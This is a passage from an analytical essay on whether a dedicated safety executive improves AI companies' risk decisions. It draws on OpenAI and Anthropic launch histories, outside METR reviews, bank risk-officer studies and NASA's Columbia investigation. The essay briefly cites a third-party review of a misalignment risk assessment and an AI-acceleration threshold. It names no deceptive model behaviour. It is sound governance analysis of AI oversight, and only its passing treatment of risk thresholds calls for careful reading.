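The bigger problem with the comparison is that preparedness work continued without a head. In April 2025 OpenAI said it had put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread preparedness work across several teams. Agarwal decided which safeguards a model needed, which is much of what a head of preparedness might be expected to do. The comparison therefore tests whether the title matters rather than whether a company needs somebody senior doing the work. OpenAI's record suggests that it can reach inconvenient findings without a head of preparedness, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a head who stayed for three years would have helped.

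### Launches that got ahead of the review

The oldest relevant case predates the post of senior safety executive. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of their most powerful models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used the model. It later confirmed that it had, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

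Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, according to a 2025 account by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey. OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told directors the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

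Microsoft staff decided to run the test, and no dedicated safety executive stopped them. The joint board had the strongest formal power over a release, the right to approve or block it, but couldn't use it because its members didn't know about the test. A safety executive with direct access to deployment records might have noticed the test, but an executive at OpenAI would have had such access to Microsoft's servers only if the two companies had agreed to it in advance. This is a good argument for giving an executive information as well as a veto, but weak evidence about whether the executive would have used either.

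GPT-4o is a better test, since OpenAI had both a head of preparedness and a framework by then. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process."

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said the tests took place in one week. The team member said this was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been compressed and the team was rethinking how it worked. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

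The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked from incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI's report, published in August 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. That rating still allowed release, so it would not have stopped the launch even if the first assessment was wrong.

The company's leaders chose the date, and Madry's team fitted its work around it. A former senior employee said in 2025 that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power at OpenAI. If that is right, even a comparatively powerful safety head did not get another week, though he may not have asked for one. OpenAI reassigned him about two months later and has not said whether the reassignment was connected to the schedule.

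The rethink doesn't seem to have given testers more time, either. In April 2025, a few weeks after Candela left, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for assessments that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that its practices remained rigorous. Testing was short whether or not the post was filled, which suggests that the launch schedule affected testing time more than the post did.

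### Similar findings at two companies

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. They made nearly the same decision eight weeks apart, although Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI had no head of preparedness.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under its AI Safety Level 3 standards, a stricter set of safeguards it had never activated before. These included stronger protection for the model's weights and classifiers that block dangerous questions about weapons. In one trial, people using the model scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not established that it had.

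Under the policy in force, this decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan defended it publicly and told TIME that the company wanted to err on the side of caution. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a dedicated officer taking part in a declaration with practical drawbacks, since the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

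But the policy already required caution when the results were ambiguous, so an officer who wanted to avoid the safeguards would have had to argue that the results were reassuring. Kaplan may have insisted on caution, or he may simply have followed the rule when nobody objected.

Anthropic had also made the finding easier to comply with by narrowing its security standard about a week before the launch. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Proposing changes to the policy was one of the RSO's duties. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since stopping a trusted insider is very difficult, but the timing makes this a weaker example of a company keeping an inconvenient promise.

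In July, OpenAI's SAG reviewed ChatGPT agent and endorsed treating it as High capability in biology without definitive evidence. Existing staff ran the tests. The post of head of preparedness had been empty for nearly four months, so the decision can't be credited to a sitting head. Candela, an earlier head, may have contributed to it by helping prepare the framework that the staff and SAG used.

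OpenAI's decision was also easier than Anthropic's because a competitor had already launched a model under similar restrictions without obvious commercial harm, and OpenAI had spent more than a year on its own safeguards. Neither company is known to have delayed its launch because of the finding.

Both companies had a written threshold, a habit of choosing caution when in doubt, and safeguards that were nearly ready. Together these seem enough to explain both decisions. The comparison shows that another company could reach a very similar result with a committee, but it doesn't show that the RSO was irrelevant at Anthropic.

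### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

Anthropic had a serving RSO throughout 2026, and the year produced both a good and a bad example of how its procedures work.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had revised its February assessment for the worse. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts.

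This is a fair example of a company reporting its own mistake. However, the gap lasted 11 months, and the February Risk Report, which the chief executive and the RSO had to approve, did not include it. Anthropic's staff eventually found the problem, but it isn't known whether the RSO was involved.

The bad example is Anthropic's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarised the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

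Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which staff thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but they also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this caveat with the public wording.

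For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to the private version and a large amount of other internal data. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

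The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, given how uncertain the measurement is. Brinsa reported that by October most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how they modelled the difficulty of the tests.

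Anthropic's public sentence was also a reasonable statement of its staff's best guess, but it left out how unsure they were. Readers would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, when according to the private version it might not have been. Leaving out uncertainty like this matters most when a company is close to the threshold.

The RSO also had to approve the August report, and so could have insisted on the fuller wording. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone suggested it. Brinsa identifies the RSO in November as Sam McCandlish, who had held the post before Kaplan. In a candid response on X that would have been more useful in August, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

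Anthropic had a dedicated officer, but METR, an outside organization, still had to correct its August report. METR had already found in the spring that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR could correct the August report only because Anthropic gave it access, from 12 August to 29 October, to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff interviews. If McCandlish arranged that access, it may be the most valuable thing he did as RSO all year, but neither he nor Anthropic appears to have said who arranged it.

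Anthropic had two kinds of control over what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal report. METR's reviewers saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up.

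That explanation is plausible, and McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They also leave the public dependent on METR's judgment about whether a threshold was crossed, when Anthropic's own executives had reached the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic has since changed its position. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's report may have prompted the change, although Anthropic's earlier warning to investors suggests that it was already moving toward this position.

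### Robinson's resignation

Robinson's essay in The Atlantic is useful because he worked on OpenAI's safety reports and saw every head of preparedness come and go. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But at the pace he complained about, he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance even to think about large changes, according to a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. He concluded that stronger incentives from outside the company were much of the answer.

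If Robinson is right, a competent, honest head of preparedness who is willing to object can still make little difference, because nobody has time to do the work that would support an objection. This fits the Washington Post's reporting on GPT-4o. But it is one former employee's view, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm before he published it. The quoted passages do not describe a particular launch that a safety executive tried and failed to stop.

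OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said, and listed tighter security in research, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

Pusateri could point to OpenAI, which had just cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra launch and stopped training its most capable models, having already delayed work on Astra in August. An effective safety executive should produce decisions like these. But OpenAI made them after the Hugging Face breach, during a run of disclosures about its agents, and when nobody was publicly in the post. Outside pressure explains the decisions at least as well as anything a particular executive did.

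Robinson also made a more specific criticism, which more pauses would not address. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns or financial collapses. OpenAI's quoted reply did not mention hiring people with this experience.

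## Evidence from banks and spaceflight

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from industries that have spent decades trying to prevent disasters. Banks and NASA have long employed people in jobs similar to head of preparedness, and both have had disasters anyway. Researchers and accident investigators have studied what those people could and could not do.

Individual bank disasters have happened both with and without a chief risk officer in place. JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when a flawed trading strategy cost it $6 billion in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, Banking Dive reported, and it collapsed in a bank run in March 2023. But there are enough banks for researchers to compare many of them over many years, which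 nobody can do with AI companies.

### Stronger risk management at American banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US banking companies from 1995 to 2010. Together they held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. The paper's index measures the strength of each bank's risk management in each year. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average one.

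The study measured each bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. This measure, called tail risk, averaged 4.7% across the banks.

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after controls for size, profits, loans and funding. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13% fall in tail risk. For the average bank, that would mean losing about 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. The fall was smaller, about 5%, when they compared different banks with each other. Banks that scored well just before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

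The main weakness is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a strong risk officer, in which case the officer contributes little to the lower risk. Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for its culture only if that culture stays the same. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia, since one bank's culture could hardly have caused its peers' changes. A higher index was still linked to lower tail risk, although banks of similar size may have changed in other ways at the same time.

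Ellul and Yerramilli also found that the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. This suggests that a bank's culture is slow to change and affects both the risks it takes and the controls it accepts. They think both explanations are probably partly right and very difficult to separate.

In a supplementary test that matters more for AI companies than the main result, the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the risk officer's power, based on relative pay, and the board committee's quality. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while a more powerful officer was associated mainly with higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk. The study is therefore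 much stronger evidence for combining a strong officer with an active, informed committee than for having a strong officer alone.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reported to. They compared how North American banks were organised in 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Their full sample had 372 banks, but they had details of reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones.

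The 85 banks lost 26% of their share value on average. After controls for size, capital, lending and other features, share returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line. Return on equity showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. Aebi and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict of interest, because a chief executive who wants growth may neglect an officer whose job is to restrain it.

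This is weaker support than it looks for giving a head of preparedness direct access to the board, because the officer reported to the board at only seven of the banks and to the chief executive at only six. If one of those six had lost everything instead of the average 26%, the group's average would have fallen by about 12 points. The 52-point gap between the two groups is also implausibly large for a reporting line to cause by itself. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board in 2006 were unusual, and probably differed in other ways that the controls missed.

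Some of the study's other results, which rest on more banks, give less support to formal arrangements. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee had returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. These are associations in a small sample and don't show that holding more meetings would raise returns, but they fit Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that what a committee does matters.

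Banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. A direct line to the board helps a safety executive only if the directors want to hear about danger. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions, which should help if they follow this rule when a delay is expensive.

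### How a risk officer could increase risk

The finding that most challenges supporters of safety posts comes from *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), which tracked the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. After several corporate scandals around 2000, regulators tried to limit risk-taking, and many banks appointed chief risk officers to show that they were complying.

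Banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, including credit derivatives and swaps, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. They were no more likely to use older and safer kinds, such as futures. If these banks had simply been more enthusiastic about derivatives in general, they would probably have used more of both. JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The whole market was also growing quickly, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison across banks.

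Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that risk officers had their own agenda. Risk specialists had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, and they won it back by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken, instead of simply preventing losses. Someone with that goal can see a complex derivative as a useful tool.

The second explanation is "moral licensing", psychologists' term for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Pernell and colleagues suggest that this can happen in organisations too. In their account, once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, its trading desk managers felt that somebody else was taking care of risk, and they policed their own behaviour less.

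Suppose the product teams at an AI company find 60% of the serious flaws in their own models, and a new safety executive finds half of the rest. The share of flaws that everyone misses would fall from 40% to 20%. If the teams then relaxed and found only 40%, the company would miss 30%, and half of the improvement would be lost. The teams would have to become much more careless, finding only 20%, to cancel out the executive's work completely and return the company to missing 40%.

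I find the licensing explanation plausible, but derivatives holdings are indirect evidence for it. Holdings would also rise if the officers actively recommended derivatives, or if banks planning to trade more of them appointed an officer first. In one of Ellul and Yerramilli's comparisons, banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management the following year, which gives some support to the last possibility. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily lead to losses. Pernell herself pointed to Canada, where many banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives.

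The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pernell and colleagues examined what happened at banks that had the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli examined how much power and support came with it. One bank might appoint a weak risk officer, trade more derivatives and become riskier, while another with a powerful officer and a busy committee became safer. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives in the crisis. That finding no longer held in the later version, after they accounted for how much more the very largest banks traded.

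AI companies could develop both problems. Sam Altman advertised for a head of preparedness who would limit the harm from AI without losing its benefits, which is close to maximising risk-adjusted returns. That goal is sensible, but an executive who succeeds by making launches possible may become reluctant to stop one. In a letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, quoted by Governance Intelligence, Warren Buffett gave his answer to licensing: "I believe a CEO must not delegate risk control." OpenAI's rule that its chief executive accepts the residual risk keeps responsibility with the boss, whatever the rule's other faults, and the three lines of defence work on a similar principle.

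### When the law required the post

All three studies are limited because most of the banks chose whether to have a chief risk officer. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the field, emphasizes that cause is hard to establish because a bank's wider governance also shapes its risk management.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a way around this. It required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) tested the effects of these requirements using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

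The study first compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. If the new posts reduced risk, then risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create them. The study then compared banks just below and just above the size thresholds. A bank with $49 billion in assets is much like one with $51 billion, but only the larger one had to appoint an officer.

Neither test showed that a chief risk officer or a risk committee reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased it. Risk fell after Dodd-Frank passed, but it fell at banks generally, so the new posts don't seem to explain the decline. The law also introduced stress tests and trading restrictions, which may explain some of it.

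Of the four studies, this one is the best designed to test causation, but it covers a narrow case. To get enough banks, the researchers had to compare banks with $20 billion in assets to banks with up to $80 billion, and these differ in many ways besides the law. The largest banks had until January 2015 to comply, so some had the new post for only a short part of the study. An officer the law forces on a reluctant bank may also be weaker than one the bank wanted. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that other aspects of risk management may matter more than whether a bank has the post, and they do not think they have refuted Ellul and Yerramilli.

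One of those aspects may be how precisely a board limits risk in advance. *Risk governance*, a later study of US banks, found that boards' "risk appetite" practices, in which directors decide how much risk the bank may take, were strongly associated with the bank's performance and tail risk. The finding has the same self-selection problem, but it suggests that a risk officer may need clear limits to enforce.

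### The safety staff at NASA

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could damage the shuttle. But tanks had shed foam on many earlier flights, and because those shuttles had returned safely, managers gradually came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

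After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission described NASA's safety system as "silent", because budget cuts had left it without enough people, independence or authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found much the same problems. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not challenge the analysis. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not do detailed analyses of their own, so the programme's engineers had more information in any argument.

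NASA had safety staff, procedures and meetings, but the people best placed to object had neither the evidence nor the standing to do so, so nobody needed to suppress an objection. The White House, Congress and NASA headquarters also put pressure on the programme by "creating resource and schedule strains", according to the investigators (quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*). Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

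The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority (Spaceflight Now published the full wording). The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", as NASA quotes the recommendation. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," investigator Stephen Turcotte told reporters. The board wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report to Congress on its progress every year.

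Under this arrangement, managers can run the programme as they like within the requirements, but they can't relax a requirement because it has become inconvenient. Someone with the same power at OpenAI would set the capability thresholds and the standard for safeguards, and Altman would need that person's permission to make an exception. He could still decide when to launch a model that met the standard, so this power is different from a veto over launches. It needs a more precise standard than "sufficiently minimize", as does having the safety executive and the chief executive sign separate statements.

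In its follow-up review, NASA treated the lack of authority and independence as an agency-wide problem. It created the technical authority and later moved it into its field centres, where engineering and safety managers outside each programme's chain of command now hold it. This keeps the reviewers close to the engineering work but makes them somewhat less independent of it. AI companies face the same trade-off when they decide whether to put safety staff in the research department.

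It is hard to say how well the authority worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been 67% (0.982²²). NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, either of which might have prevented an accident even if no one's authority had changed. The Columbia investigation is therefore good evidence about how a dependent safety office fails, but it gives much less reason to think that an independent one succeeds.

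### From banks and shuttles to AI models

To apply this evidence to AI companies, we have to assume that they share the conditions that helped or hindered risk officers elsewhere. They clearly share some of them. AI companies have launch dates and rivals, as NASA had a flight schedule and banks had competitors earning more. Their safety executives rely on tests, logs and explanations from the teams they review, much as NASA's safety staff relied on the programme's engineers.

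Disasters are also rare in all three industries, which makes a reviewer's job harder. A reviewer can reasonably object to ten projects that each have a 5% chance of disaster and still look wrong ten times if they all turn out well. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions safely between Challenger and Columbia, and each one made people worried about foam a little less persuasive.

The comparison is weaker for measuring risk. A bank's risk officer can predict how often daily losses will exceed a certain amount, then check the prediction within a year or two by counting the days when they did. An AI company has no comparable record of losses. Robinson led the safety reports for twelve launches. Twelve launches without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 22% per launch, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, so a safety executive can learn almost nothing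 from the record.

Mikes found that risk staff at some banks concentrate on measurement, while those at others distrust the numbers and give managers scenarios and expert opinions instead. A head of preparedness has to work mostly in the second way. The studies of US banks do not separate the two approaches, so they don't show whether sceptical risk officers reduce losses.

Banks and AI companies also differ in who suffers the harm. The bank studies mostly measure danger by share prices, and so by what shareholders lose. Shareholders have an obvious reason to support an officer who protects them from those losses. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company, so its safety executive has fewer natural allies inside it. Evidence that risk officers protect shareholders therefore doesn't show that safety executives will protect the public.

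Finally, bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books, and in Britain they can punish a senior manager personally. A risk officer who loses an argument can remind colleagues that the supervisor will ask about it. AI regulators are newer and have less power, so a safety executive's warnings carry less weight. But weaker regulation could make the post more valuable. Perhaps the risk officers Dodd-Frank required made no measurable difference because supervisors were already doing much of their work, while at an AI company the safety executive may be the only person doing it.

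Each of the main findings supports a different hypothesis about AI companies.

| Hypothesis | Evidence | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A senior safety executive and an active, informed board committee together reduce the risk of rare, large losses | Ellul and Yerramilli | Cautious companies may choose both |
| An executive who reports to the board is more effective than one who reports to the chief executive | Aebi and colleagues | The result depends on 13 banks |
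| Appointing an executive makes other teams less careful | Pernell and colleagues | Banks may have appointed officers because they planned to take more risk |
| A law that requires the post changes little by itself | Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Bank supervisors may already have been doing the job |
| Safety staff who depend on a team for money and analysis stop challenging it | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | It comes from one agency, which investigators studied after a disaster |

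I put the most weight on the last hypothesis because it relies only on people finding it hard to argue with those who pay them and know more than they do. This is as true in a research department as in a shuttle programme, and the hypothesis doesn't require a measure of catastrophic risk or a long record of losses.

The hypothesis about careless teams is the easiest for an AI company to test on itself. The company could record who first noticed each serious flaw in a model, and check whether product teams find a smaller share of the flaws after a new safety executive arrives. A smaller share would not prove that the teams had become less careful, because a good executive will find some flaws before they do. If the teams were also running fewer tests of their own, licensing would be a much more likely explanation.
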